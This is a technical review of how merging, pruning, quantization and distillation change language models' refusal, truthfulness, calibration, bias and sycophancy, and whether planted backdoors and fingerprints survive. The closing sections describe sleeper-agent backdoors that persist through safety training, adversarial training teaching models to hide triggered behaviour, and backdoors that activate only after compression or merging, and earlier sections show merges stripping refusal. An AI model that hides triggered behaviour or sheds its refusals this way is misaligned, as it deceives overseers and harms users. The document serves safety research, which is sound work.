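Merging needs little computing power and often no training data, and public model hubs host tens of thousands of merged models, according to Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*. The simplest method is a weighted average. For two source models with weights θ_A and θ_B, and a mixing weight λ between 0 and 1,

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_A + \lambda\,\theta_B$$

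Task arithmetic instead adds task vectors to the model that all the source models started from:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_i \lambda_i \tau_i, \qquad \tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_{\text{base}}$$

If the λs add up to 1, the base weights cancel and the merged model is a weighted average of the fine-tuned models. The λs don't have to add up to 1, so a developer can add several task vectors at full strength.

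SLERP, short for spherical linear interpolation, follows an arc between the two models instead of a straight line. If Ω is the angle between them, then

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \frac{\sin((1-\lambda)\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_A + \frac{\sin(\lambda\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_B$$

Averaging (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives (0.5, 0.5), which is shorter than either. SLERP gives about (0.71, 0.71), which keeps the original length of 1. When the two models' weight vectors are nearly parallel, the two methods give almost the same result.

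TIES and DARE change the task vectors before combining them. TIES first sets the smallest changes in each task vector to zero. For each weight, it then adds up the remaining changes and averages only those with the same sign as the total. DARE sets a random share *p* of the changes to zero and divides the rest by 1 − *p*, which keeps the expected change the same. DARE-TIES combines DARE's random removal with TIES's sign rule.

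Averaging two networks trained from scratch usually ruins both, because neurons that do the same job can be in different positions. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain that models fine-tuned from one parent keep its arrangement of neurons and stay close together. If *K* limits how fast the slope of the loss can change, then

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{avg}}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_1) + \mathcal{L}(\theta_2)\big) \le \tfrac{K}{8}\,\lVert \theta_1 - \theta_2 \rVert^2$$

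The closer the source models are, the smaller the possible extra loss. But the bound compares the merged model with the average of its sources, so if one source refuses well and the other badly, a merged model whose refusal is halfway between theirs would still satisfy the bound.

### One misaligned model

In a 2024 paper subtitled *One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, Hammoud and colleagues found that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can make the result unsafe. To prevent this, they generated safety examples and used them to choose the mixing weights, which a developer has to do again for each new merge.

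Ma, Shi and colleagues later made 120 merged models by combining each of three chat models with either a maths model or an uncensored one, using four methods and five mixing weights. The table shows harmful compliance on 400 plain requests. An answer counted as harmful only if two separate judges agreed.

| Chat model | Before merging | Merged with maths model | Merged with uncensored model |
|---|---|---|---|
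| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | as low as 9% | up to 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | as low as 7% | up to 54% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 48% | 51–65% | 51–65% |

The apparent improvement from merging with a maths model is mostly a scoring error on requests for copyrighted text. The harm from merging with the uncensored model is real, and in Qwen and Llama it grew steadily with the mixing weight. Mistral, which complied with nearly half the requests before merging, got worse when merged with either type of model.

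The four merging methods gave results within 3.5 percentage points of each other, so the choice of partner mattered far more than the choice of method. Merging with a partner that hasn't been uncensored can also weaken refusal. Merging Qwen with a model fine-tuned on Alpaca, one of the everyday instruction sets that weakened refusal in the study by Qi and colleagues, raised harmful compliance from 20% to 28%. These figures cover only plain requests, and they didn't predict how well a merged model would resist jailbreaks.

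Refusal held up much better when all the source models came from one safety-trained parent and had kept its safe behaviour. In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave several copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct further preference training, each for a different mix of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, then merged the copies using 13 methods. The parent scored 91.2 on Salad-Bench, a safety test, and the merged models scored between 88.0 and 92.2.

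A merged model can also be less safe than any of its sources. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025, *LED-Merging*) used task arithmetic to combine a 13-billion-parameter chat model that complied with 28% of harmful requests and a coding model that complied with 16%. The merged model complied with 37%, which testing each source model separately would not have revealed.

### When one task vector is much larger

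A merge can also lose a skill because the skill's task vector is small. Suppose fine-tuning one model for refusal and another for harm grading changes the same four weights, and the refusal changes are five times larger.

| Weight | Refusal change | Grading change | Plain average | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| 3 | +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
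| 4 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

If TIES trims nothing here, it picks the refusal vector's sign on weights 1 and 2 and discards the grading changes there, which have the opposite sign. The signs agree on weights 3 and 4, so TIES averages the two changes.

The two task vectors are at right angles, so neither skill opposes the other overall. To see how much of the grading vector *g* remains in the merged change *m*, we can calculate

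$$\frac{m \cdot g}{g \cdot g} = \frac{0.02}{0.04} = 0.5 \;\text{ for the average}, \qquad \frac{-0.04}{0.04} = -1 \;\text{ for TIES}$$

Averaging keeps half of what the grading model learned. TIES reverses it.

*Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* reports a real case with two versions of Gemma-3-1B, a small chat model from Google. One had learned to grade medical requests on a four-level scale of harm, and the other to refuse jailbreaks. The experiment merged them with equal weights. The refusal gaps below are calculated from the published rates.

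| Model | Grading accuracy | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts refused | Refusal gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared parent | 0.3% | 28.7% | 7.1% | 21.6 |
| Grading model | 77.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.8 |
| Refusal model | 0.8% | 88.0% | 26.2% | 61.8 |
| Average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 19.0% | 62.1 |
| SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 19.5% | 61.7 |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 25.7% | 56.5 |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 27.1% | 58.2 |

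Refusal survived all four merging methods, even though one of the source models, the grading model, refused almost nothing. Averaging reduced refusal of harmful requests and over-refusal of harmless ones by about the same amount, so it preserved the whole gap between them. Merging with a model that doesn't refuse therefore doesn't always remove refusal.

After merging, the model's scores for grading the harmfulness of requests fell to near zero. Random guessing among four grades would be right about a quarter of the time, so these scores suggest that most of the answers weren't grades. A merged model might still detect how harmful a request is but refuse it instead of grading it. The paper describes the result as a loss of harm recognition, but these scores can't establish that.

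### Does size explain the collapse?

The paper attributes this to the size of the task vectors. In every layer, the refusal vector was four to five times as long as the grading vector, plausibly because the refusal model had trained on about 262,000 examples and the grading model on about 9,000. The two vectors were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.011. The refusal vector won 73.5% of the sign conflicts.

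To test this explanation, the researchers retrained the refusal model on 9,000 examples and repeated the merges. Very large weight changes became about 40 times rarer. Under DARE-TIES, grading accuracy rose from 0.8% to 20.0%, while refusal of jailbreaks fell from 85.3% to 29.2%. That fits the explanation, although 20% is still worse than guessing. With the other three methods, grading accuracy stayed at or below 10.5%, which doesn't fit it well.

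The rerun also confounds the size of the refusal vector with the strength of refusal, because the new refusal model by itself refused 77.0% of jailbreaks, compared with 88.0% for the original. Shrinking the original refusal vector to the length of the grading vector would separate the two, but the paper leaves this to future work.

Another possible cause is that equal weighting halves both task vectors, and grading may need more than half of its update to work. Merging the grading model with its own parent at equal weights would test this. The experiment covers only one model with a billion parameters, one pair of skills and one mixing weight. A different weight might have kept both skills.

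### Blending a model with its safety-trained parent

Merging can also reverse some of the damage that fine-tuning does to refusal. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four tasks and averaged each result with the original model. This is the same as keeping a fraction λ of the task vector:

$$(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{parent}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{tuned}} = \theta_{\text{parent}} + \lambda\,\tau$$

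The parent complied with 1.2% of 330 harmful requests.

| Task | Task score, tuned → blended | Harmful compliance, tuned → blended |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 0.57 → 0.57 | 38.9% → 4.1% |
| Reasoning | 0.68 → 0.69 | 14.8% → 6.4% |
| Code | 0.74 → 0.75 | 11.7% → 4.3% |
| Using software tools | 0.96 → 0.96 | 3.5% → 2.4% |

Surprisingly, the task scores didn't fall. But the medical score measures how closely an answer resembles a reference answer, and the untuned parent already scored 0.52, so the test isn't demanding. The best mixing weights were around 0.5 to 0.6, and higher weights brought back more harmful compliance.

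Plain averaging did much better than SLERP and DARE, which left harmful compliance on the medical task at 24.3% and 23.4%. Model Stock, which merges three fine-tuned copies with the parent, reduced harmful compliance to 2.1%, lower than averaging did, but its task score was slightly lower too (0.55 against 0.57). The choice of method can therefore matter, even though SLERP and averaging gave nearly identical results in the Gemma experiment.

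*Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors to Achieve Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-Offs in LLMs* (Thakkar et al., 2024) combined a task vector for medicine or finance with one from alignment training. It reports large gains in safety with little or no loss of performance in the specialist field. This repair needs a source of alignment, such as the alignment vector used here. When *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) blended chat models with their untuned base models for a different purpose, scores on a toxicity test fell to about the base models' level.

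### Choosing which layers to repair

Averaging every layer weakens the new skill even in layers where fine-tuning did no harm. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, repair only the layers that seem to have become less safe. They first subtract the untuned base model's weights from the chat model's, which gives a matrix *V* for each layer that represents alignment training. If Δ*W* is what fine-tuning with LoRA changed in the layer, the test is

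$$\rho = \cos\big(\Delta W,\; C\,\Delta W\big), \qquad C = \frac{V V^{\top}}{\lVert V \rVert}$$

Multiplying by *C* keeps the part of a layer's change that lies along directions that alignment training used. Suppose alignment training used only the first of two directions. If one layer's change is (4, 3), it becomes (4, 0), and the cosine similarity between the two is 0.8. If a second layer's change is (3, 4), it becomes (3, 0), and the similarity is 0.6. With a threshold of 0.7, the method would leave the first layer alone and repair the second by averaging its change with the corresponding change from a copy of the chat model trained on safety examples.

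Djuhera and colleagues compared this with blending in the whole parent. Each cell gives accuracy on the task, then harmful compliance.

| Model and task | Fine-tuned | Blended with parent | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 78.2% / 28.3% | 77.1% / 13.5% | 78.5% / 8.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, maths | 77.0% / 22.1% | 65.7% / 17.7% | 78.4% / 10.1% |
| Llama-2-7B, medical questions | 72.6% / 12.5% | 64.5% / 8.1% | 72.2% / 8.1% |

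Here blending lowered Qwen's maths score by 11 points, while SafeMERGE hardly affected task accuracy. SafeMERGE also had the advantage of using up to 2,500 safety examples, while blending needs none. The main comparison leaves out over-refusal, so some of the improvement could come from added caution. Plain averaging was the most reliable way to combine the selected layers. TIES worked for Llama-2 on maths but failed in the other cases tested.

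Ma, Shi and colleagues use nearly the opposite test to repair merges. They compare a chat model with a copy that has had its refusal direction removed, and treat the difference as the part of the weights that carries refusal. They then remove from the partner model's task vector any changes to that part. When Qwen was merged with an uncensored model, this reduced harmful compliance from 46% to 18% with no loss in maths. When the partner had lost its refusals through ordinary training, harmful compliance fell only from 47% to 45%.

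### Keeping contested weights apart

LED-Merging is designed to prevent damage during the merge. It estimates how much each weight matters for each skill, including safety, in both the base model and the fine-tuned one, and selects the weights that matter in both. It then drops any weight selected for more than one skill, so that no two task vectors change the same weight.

Ma, Liu and colleagues merged the chat version of Mistral-7B with a maths model:

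| Model | Harmful compliance | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 54.8% | 50.2% |
| Maths model | 46.0% | 75.4% |
| Task arithmetic | 55.8% | 60.9% |
| TIES | 62.0% | 59.2% |
| LED-Merging without the last step | 63.0% | 72.9% |
| LED-Merging | 16.0% | 50.3% |

The last step cut harmful compliance by 47 points but removed almost all the maths skill that the merge was meant to add. The merged model is now safer than either source model and no better at maths than the chat model alone.

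Merging three versions of Llama-3-8B, for chat, maths and code, also gave a poor trade-off between safety and ability. The merged model's harmful compliance was 20.8%, close to the chat model's 21.5% and well below the 32.0% from task arithmetic. But it scored only 52.4% in maths, compared with 81.1% for the chat model and 79.0% for the maths model. The clear gain was on one coding test, where it scored 44.6% against the coding model's 33.6%.

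Some merged models in the study could no longer follow instructions, and Ma, Liu and colleagues marked these as failures instead of crediting them with low harmful compliance. They don't report over-refusal for the merged models that still worked, so it is unclear how LED-Merging made Mistral so much safer than either of its source models.

### Merging for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

Yang, Jin and colleagues asked whether developers should train one model on a mixture of data for all three goals or train separate models and merge them. Their own merging method splits each layer's task vector into simple pieces and keeps the strongest. It then adjusts the pieces from different models so they interfere less, and gives more weight to models with unusually large changes.

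The table shows results for Llama-3-8B. Higher scores are better throughout. The honesty test measures how often a model avoids making things up, and a higher OR-Bench score means fewer needless refusals.

| Version | Helpfulness | Honesty | Salad-Bench (safety) | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 58.8 | 53.5 | 91.2 | 27.0 |
| Best data mixture | 60.4 | 55.6 | 92.1 | 50.1 |
| Plain average | 59.6 | 57.8 | 91.7 | 41.5 |
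| Their merging method | 59.6 | 58.2 | 89.9 | 69.3 |

Yang, Jin and colleagues report an overall gain of 15.0% for their merging method and 10.2% for the best data mixture. About three quarters of the gain from merging comes from the harmlessness score, which averages the safety and OR-Bench scores. All of that improvement is on OR-Bench, while the safety score fell by a little over a point. The merged model refuses far fewer requests needlessly, which is useful, but it isn't safer. It also scored slightly lower on helpfulness than the model trained on mixed data.

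Merging Mistral-7B had a different drawback, which was lower honesty. All 13 merging methods reduced the honesty score, by between 0.4 and 6.1 points, while training on mixed data reduced it by at most 0.2. The paper's method did raise the safety score from 78.1 to 84.3 and the OR-Bench score from 74.7 to 80.3.

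## Do truthfulness and admitted uncertainty survive?

Truthfulness and admitted uncertainty often weaken under heavy compression. Removing half the weights of two chat models lowered their scores for true answers, and some pruned or quantized models became much less likely to answer "unknown" when a question had no clear answer. Merging a chat model part of the way back to its base model makes its confidence better match its accuracy but lowers its score on a toxicity test. Researchers have hardly tested whether honesty, as distinct from truthfulness, survives.

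### What the tests measure

TruthfulQA has 817 questions, such as what happens if you swallow watermelon seeds, designed to elicit common falsehoods from a model. In the multiple-choice version, the model gets a question right if it gives the best answer the highest probability. In the open version, the model writes an answer, and a judge decides whether it is true and whether it is informative.

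A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Confidence here usually means the probability that the model gives to its chosen answer. The standard measure, expected calibration error, sorts *N* answers into groups with similar confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_g - \text{confidence}_g\big|$$

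where *n*_g is the number of answers in group *g*. Suppose a model answers ten questions with 90% confidence and gets six right, then answers ten more with 60% confidence and again gets six right. Its error is ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0 = 0.15. A low error doesn't require knowledge. A model that guesses on four-option questions with 25% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

Abstention means declining to choose an answer when a question doesn't give enough information. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes many such questions. One might mention an old man and a young man and ask which of them is bad with computers. If the text gives no clue, the right answer is "unknown". However, *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) finds that models sometimes pick "unknown" just because it is an option, even on problems they can solve. The same paper cites an earlier benchmark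 on which fine-tuning lowered abstention performance by 24%, so retraining a pruned model to recover lost performance, or training an enlarged one, could also weaken abstention.

To measure honesty itself, a test must compare a model's statements with its beliefs, as MASK does. Suppose that a parent model believes the right answer to 80 questions but gives it for only 60 when pressured to lie. Under the same pressure, a pruned version believes the right answer to 40 and gives it for 30. The number of true answers has halved, but each model lied on a quarter of the questions it knew. Overconfidence can also mislead people, but calibration and abstention tests don't check whether a model contradicts its own beliefs.

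### True answers after pruning

In *Pruning Weights but Not Truth*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2025) used Wanda to remove half the weights of several chat models. The table shows the models' TruthfulQA results before and after pruning.

| Model | Best answer chosen | True answers | Informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 33.5% → 24.1% | 67.8% → 60.1% | 57.5% → 50.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 38.6% → 29.2% | 60.1% → 55.1% | 27.5% → 23.7% |

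General ability also fell. Llama-3.1's accuracy on yes-or-no reading questions dropped from 82.5% to 60.5%, so the lower TruthfulQA scores may not reflect a loss specific to truthfulness. Quantizing the same model to 4 bits did much less harm. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (Fu, Long and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model's share of true answers stayed above 59%.

Pruning also made truth harder to read from the model's internal state. Fu, Li and colleagues trained probes to tell true statements, such as "The city of Bhopal is in India", from false ones, and tested them on topics left out of the training. In Llama-3.1, the accuracy of a simple probe fell from 90% to 78%. A method that needs no labelled examples fell from 82% to 55%, close to chance, and the most robust probe fell from 93% to 86%. The probes tested on the pruned model were also trained on it, so retraining a probe doesn't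 fully restore its accuracy. Removing fewer weights from the layers that best separated true from false didn't help by itself. A method that also took account of how many unusually important weights each layer held raised the most robust probe's accuracy from 86% to 88–89%.

Fu, Li and colleagues call this lie detection, but they supplied the statements and the model didn't have to say anything. The probes may have got worse because the pruned model had lost some of the facts.

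Fu, Long and colleagues come closer to testing for lying. When they told quantized models to act as dishonest assistants, the models often gave false answers even though probes could still detect the truth in their internal states. A full-precision model may also lie when told to, so this gap between internal state and output doesn't show that quantization made the models less honest.

### Fewer "unknown" answers

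Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, tested three chat models on 12,148 BBQ questions whose right answer is "unknown", asking each question five times at each precision. The table gives the share of questions on which the quantized model chose the stereotyped answer at least once, among those on which the 16-bit model never did.

| Model | 8-bit | 6-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit |
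|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% |

Counting a question as newly biased after one stereotyped answer in five is lenient, but it makes little difference here. At 3-bit precision, Phi gave stereotyped answers in 19.5% of all runs on these questions. Since 21.1% of the questions were newly biased, Phi must have given stereotyped answers in about 92% of the runs on those questions (19.5 ÷ 21.1). The figures for the other two models are similar.

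At 3-bit precision, the average share of "unknown" answers fell from 76.4% to 63.1%, a relative drop of 17.4%. The models clearly became less willing to withhold judgement, but the averages only partly support Rath and Maliakkal's conclusion that they fell back on stereotypes from pretraining. Stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% to 24.2%, but the remaining answers, which name the other person, must have risen almost as much, from 6.1% to 12.7%, much as they would if the models had started guessing.

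### Does the pruning method matter?

*Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026), a companion study by the same researchers, compares three ways of removing weights. The table shows the share of stereotyped answers with half the weights removed, averaged over five kinds of bias. Guessing would give about 33%.

| Model | Unpruned | Magnitude | Wanda | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.5% | 6.2% | 6.5% | 32.8% |
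| Mistral-7B | 28.2% | 41.1% | 51.9% | 33.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 14.9% | 33.6% | 14.4% | 32.4% |

Rath and Maliakkal describe a "Smart Pruning Paradox", in which Wanda best preserves a model's language ability but most increases its bias. Mistral fits that description, since it chose the stereotype more than half the time, which is more often than guessing would produce. The other two models don't fit it at this level of pruning. Wanda left Gemma's average bias unchanged and did far less harm to Phi than magnitude pruning did, although Phi's answers still changed on about 8% of the questions it had previously answered without bias.

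When Wanda removed 70% of the weights, 48–59% of previously unbiased questions became biased by the same low standard. Guessing could account for most of this. A model that guessed afresh in every run would choose the stereotype at least once in five runs on

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^5 \approx 87\%$$

of questions, and a model that guessed once and repeated itself would do so on 33%. Gemma's answers look like guesses, with 33.2% stereotyped and 33.7% "unknown". Its use of "unknown" had been 92.9% before pruning, so it had lost nearly all its ability to recognise an unanswerable question.

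### Stereotypes in longer answers

*QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) tested compressed versions of Qwen3.6-27B, a newer and larger model. Even at about one bit per weight, the model refused 98% of openly harmful requests and answered about 97% of ambiguous BBQ questions correctly. Compression therefore does not always make a model give fewer "unknown" answers, though Ferrara notes that this model may have seen BBQ-style questions in training. Multiple-choice tests can also miss bias that appears when a model writes freely.

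Its open-ended answers were much less reassuring. A judge from a different model family found stereotypes in 23.8% of answers from the 4-bit version, 26.7% from the 2-bit version and 26.6% from the 1-bit version. A small judge from the Qwen family found them in 4.2%, 5.3% and 7.8%. Both judges found stereotypes in answers from a model that passed the short tests, but they disagree on whether compression made it worse. The independent judge's figures start at 4 bits, so they don't show how often the uncompressed parent produces stereotypes. A second open-ended benchmark gives better evidence that compression increased the rate. Between the 4-bit and 2-bit versions, it rose from 13.5% to 23.0% under the independent judge and from 3.5% to 21.9% under the Qwen judge.

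Ferrara's explanation is that compression adds noise, and noise changes close decisions first. If the model prefers one response by a margin *m*, and the noise in that margin has standard deviation σ, the chance that the preference flips is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. Removing one bit roughly doubles σ. A firm preference, with a margin of 4σ, would go from a 0.003% chance of flipping to 2.3%. A weak one, with a margin of σ, would go from 16% to 31%. Safety training rewards refusals and unbiased multiple-choice answers directly, so their margins are probably wide. It gives less attention to stereotypes in free text. The idea is plausible, but it predicts that stereotypes should become more common as precision falls, and the independent judge's nearly flat figures on the first benchmark don't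 fit that well.

### Merging a chat model with its base

Compression doesn't always harm calibration. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) finds that removing attention layers can worsen calibration in Mistral and Llama, but it improved Qwen's calibration on sentiment tasks, possibly because Qwen's confidence and accuracy fell together. Merging is more useful here because it can improve calibration without lowering accuracy.

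Instruction tuning, which *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* uses to mean all training after pretraining, makes models overconfident. On graduate-level science questions, it raised average confidence from around 40% to over 90% with little change in accuracy. The study merged tuned models with their base models at different mixing weights, where 0 is the base model and 1 is the tuned one. These are the results for Gemma-3-12B. A higher toxicity-test score is safer.

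| Mixing weight | Accuracy, general knowledge | Calibration error | Following instructions | Toxicity-test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4% | 0.02 | 19% | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.27 | 48% | 43.3 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.43 | 76% | 58.2 |
| 1 (tuned) | 39.8% | 0.53 | 77% | 86.4 |

An equal blend of the base and tuned models halved the calibration error and was more accurate than either parent, but it lost much of the tuned model's ability to follow instructions and nearly all of its improvement in toxicity. When the tuned model's weight was raised to 0.9, the merged model followed instructions almost as well as the tuned one, but its toxicity score was still 28 points worse. A developer who checked only accuracy, calibration and instruction-following would probably prefer this merge to the tuned model.

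### Is the base model a safety floor?

The study argues that the base model sets a "safety floor". The base weights are already public, so a merge adds no new risk to the community, and any merge must be at least as safe as the base model.

The first part is partly convincing, since anyone who has both models can merge them. But people who use the chat model would be worse off if its developer replaced it with a merge that scored 28 points lower.

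The claim that a merge can't be less safe than its base conflicts with the study's own results. All nine merges of Qwen-2.5-7B scored between 57.8 and 59.3 on the toxicity test, below the base model's 60.3, though the gaps are small enough to be noise. Still, averaging two models' weights doesn't guarantee behaviour between theirs. Some merges in this study were more accurate than both parents, and a merged model in the previous section complied with more harmful requests than either parent.

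Toxicity scores also don't measure how useful a model is to someone with bad intentions. Gemma's base model scored 19% on instruction following, and the merge at 0.9 scored 76%. If that merge has also lost some of its refusals, it could help with a harmful request much more effectively than the base model. The study didn't measure refusal, so it can't show whether this happened.

### Sycophancy and deception

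Sycophancy, the tendency to give way to a user's opinion, is more closely related to honesty than accuracy is. *BeHonest* (2024), an honesty benchmark, tests it as part of non-deceptiveness. The best evidence on how editing affects sycophancy comes from Shapira, Cheng and Orgad's *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026). They looked for weights in Llama-3.1-8B that made it yield to mistaken users but mattered little for ordinary answers, and set 1,000 of them to zero. The model then gave up a correct answer under pressure 37.5% of the time, down from 57.4%. Zeroing 1,000 random weights of similar size did not change this rate. General benchmark scores hardly changed in either case.

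But the edited model also became worse at accepting good corrections. Shapira and colleagues measured how far a claim moved the log-odds of the answer it supported. The shift fell from 5.59 to 3.63 when a user asserted a wrong answer. It fell further, from 6.14 to 2.86, when a reliable source corrected a wrong answer from the model. The trade-off was better in Qwen2.5-7B, where the harmful shift fell by 42% and the useful one by 25%. A test of sycophancy alone would have missed the weaker response to good corrections in both models.

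A model that gives way too easily to a user's false claim is unreliable, but it may not be dishonest. Shapira and colleagues told four frontier models in some cases that the user would see their answers, and in others that only a private grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect either way, which suggests that the models treated it as evidence and weren't just trying to please the user.

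None of these studies compares a parent with its modified version on a test like MASK, and a brief search found no direct study of sycophancy or deception in merged models. The honesty score that fell when Yang, Jin and colleagues merged versions of Mistral is closer to a measure of truthfulness than of honesty. The same is true of the TruthfulQA scores that held up in LLaMA Pro and SOLAR, so they can't show whether either enlarged model became more willing to lie.

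## Do hidden or unusual trained habits survive?

Whether a hidden or unusual trained habit survives depends on the habit and on how the network is changed. When researchers pruned models with planted faults, one fault faded faster than general ability and another faded at about the same rate. Merging a broadly misaligned model in equal parts with a harmless one removed almost all of the misalignment, but merging it with another misaligned model preserved more than 90% of it.

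### Why researchers plant habits

A habit that shows only in rare situations is hard to test for, because a tester who doesn't know the situation can't recreate it. Researchers avoid this problem by planting a habit themselves. They then know what triggers it and what the model should do, so they can count how often it happens before and after a change. They can also train a control model without the habit. But a habit planted with a few hundred examples may be stored differently in the network from one that developed over a long training run.

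### Backdoors

A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only in response to a trigger, such as a rare word in the prompt. The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) lists pruning, retraining and fine-tuning as ways to remove backdoors. Pruning should work if the backdoor sits in a few parts that the network hardly uses for ordinary inputs.

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) weakened the case for retraining as a way to remove backdoors. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), its backdoors survived fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training, which trains a model against prompts meant to provoke the bad behaviour. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger better, and so to hide the behaviour. *Here's a Free Lunch* (2024) proposed diluting a backdoor by averaging the model with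 several others from public hubs. The other models can have backdoors too, as long as they are different from the first model's.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built roughly 800 backdoored language models and pruned them in five ways. The trigger stopped some models from refusing and made others answer in a strongly negative tone. The table shows approximate results at 50% pruning. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures, using 58% as the unpruned MMLU score and subtracting the 25% expected from guessing.

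| Effect of trigger | What was pruned | Trigger works | MMLU after | Backdoor kept | Ability kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops refusals | Attention heads | 21% → 10% | 43–45% | 48% | 55–61% |
| Stops refusals | Feed-forward parts | 21% → 7% | 43–45% | 33% | 55–61% |
| Stops refusals | Single weights anywhere | 21% → 2% | 30% | 10% | 15% |
| Negative tone | Heads or feed-forward parts | 46% → 26% | 44% | 57% | 58% |

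Hughes and colleagues conclude that the refusal backdoor fades faster than general ability. Correcting for guessing narrows the difference a good deal, though it remains clear for feed-forward pruning. The test may also exaggerate the difference, because the refusal backdoor counts as working only if the pruned model writes real harmful help, which takes ability, whereas a damaged model can still sound negative.

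At 90% pruning, the negative-tone rate rose to between 61% and 81%, while MMLU accuracy fell to chance. These rates are not adjusted for negative answers that appear without the trigger, so the damaged models may simply have sounded negative to the judge. Still, pruning is clearly not a dependable way to remove hidden behaviours. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) found that ordinary backdoors, mostly in image classifiers, stayed highly effective at every level of pruning and numerical precision it tested.

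An attacker can also prepare a model to misbehave only after someone compresses or merges it, as *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) and *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) show.

### A backdoor can change shape

A surviving backdoor may not respond to the same inputs as before. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained teacher models to refuse any request that contained the string "tq". They then distilled each teacher into a smaller student using 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the trigger. They also tried six other two-letter strings to see how specific the habit was.

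| Model and trigger position | Teacher refuses: "tq" / other strings | Student refuses: "tq" / other strings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random position | 96% / 51% | 16% / 19% |
| Gemma, random position | 100% / 14% | 79% / 26% |
| Qwen, at the end | 99.5% / 99% | 95% / 44% |
| Llama, at the end | 100% / 71% | 97% / 6% |

The random-position backdoor did not transfer to the Qwen students. It transferred to the Gemma students but became less specific, while the Llama students responded to the trigger much more precisely than their teachers. When the training data always put the trigger at the end of a request, Gemma teachers still reacted to it anywhere, but their students reacted only when it came at the end. Testing the trigger only in other positions would therefore miss the students' backdoor.

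Much of this came from the training data rather than the teacher. Llama and Gemma students trained on the same prompts without a teacher learned the end-position backdoor almost as well. Sumit and colleagues also cite earlier findings that a plain rare trigger doesn't pass to a student that never sees it in training.

### Fingerprints

A fingerprint is a backdoor with a legitimate purpose. The developer trains a model to give a particular answer to a secret prompt, and can later use that prompt to show that someone else's model is a copy. Because a thief might prune or merge the copy, researchers test whether fingerprints survive these changes.

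Fingerprints seem more likely to survive merging when their secret prompts use rare tokens. *DNF* (2026) tested HashChain, which uses natural-sounding prompts, and IF, which uses rare tokens. HashChain had largely vanished once the marked model's share of the merge fell to 50% with task arithmetic or 60% with TIES, but IF survived. In *FPEdit* (2025), a fingerprint built on tokens that the model had rarely met in training worked 100% of the time at every mixing ratio. Rare tokens probably help because an unmarked model has hardly any learned response to them that could override the fingerprint.

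A simple model shows why this would help. Suppose an unmarked model prefers its ordinary answer to the secret prompt by a margin *a*, and fingerprinting adds *b* to the score of the secret answer. If the marked model makes up a share λ of the merge and the added score shrinks in proportion, the fingerprint still works when

$$\lambda b > a, \qquad \text{that is, when } \lambda > \frac{a}{b}$$

With *b* = 10, a rare-token prompt with *a* = 1 works at shares as low as 10%, while a natural prompt with *a* = 6 fails below 60%. The same reasoning would apply to any habit that has to outweigh an ordinary response.

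Surviving one kind of change doesn't imply surviving another. *CTCC* (2025) found HashChain useless even when the marked model supplied 80% of the merge, but HashChain held up fairly consistently in *EverTracer* (2025) under four kinds of pruning that removed 5% or 20% of the model. ProFlingo, also tested in *CTCC*, survived merging better than pruning.

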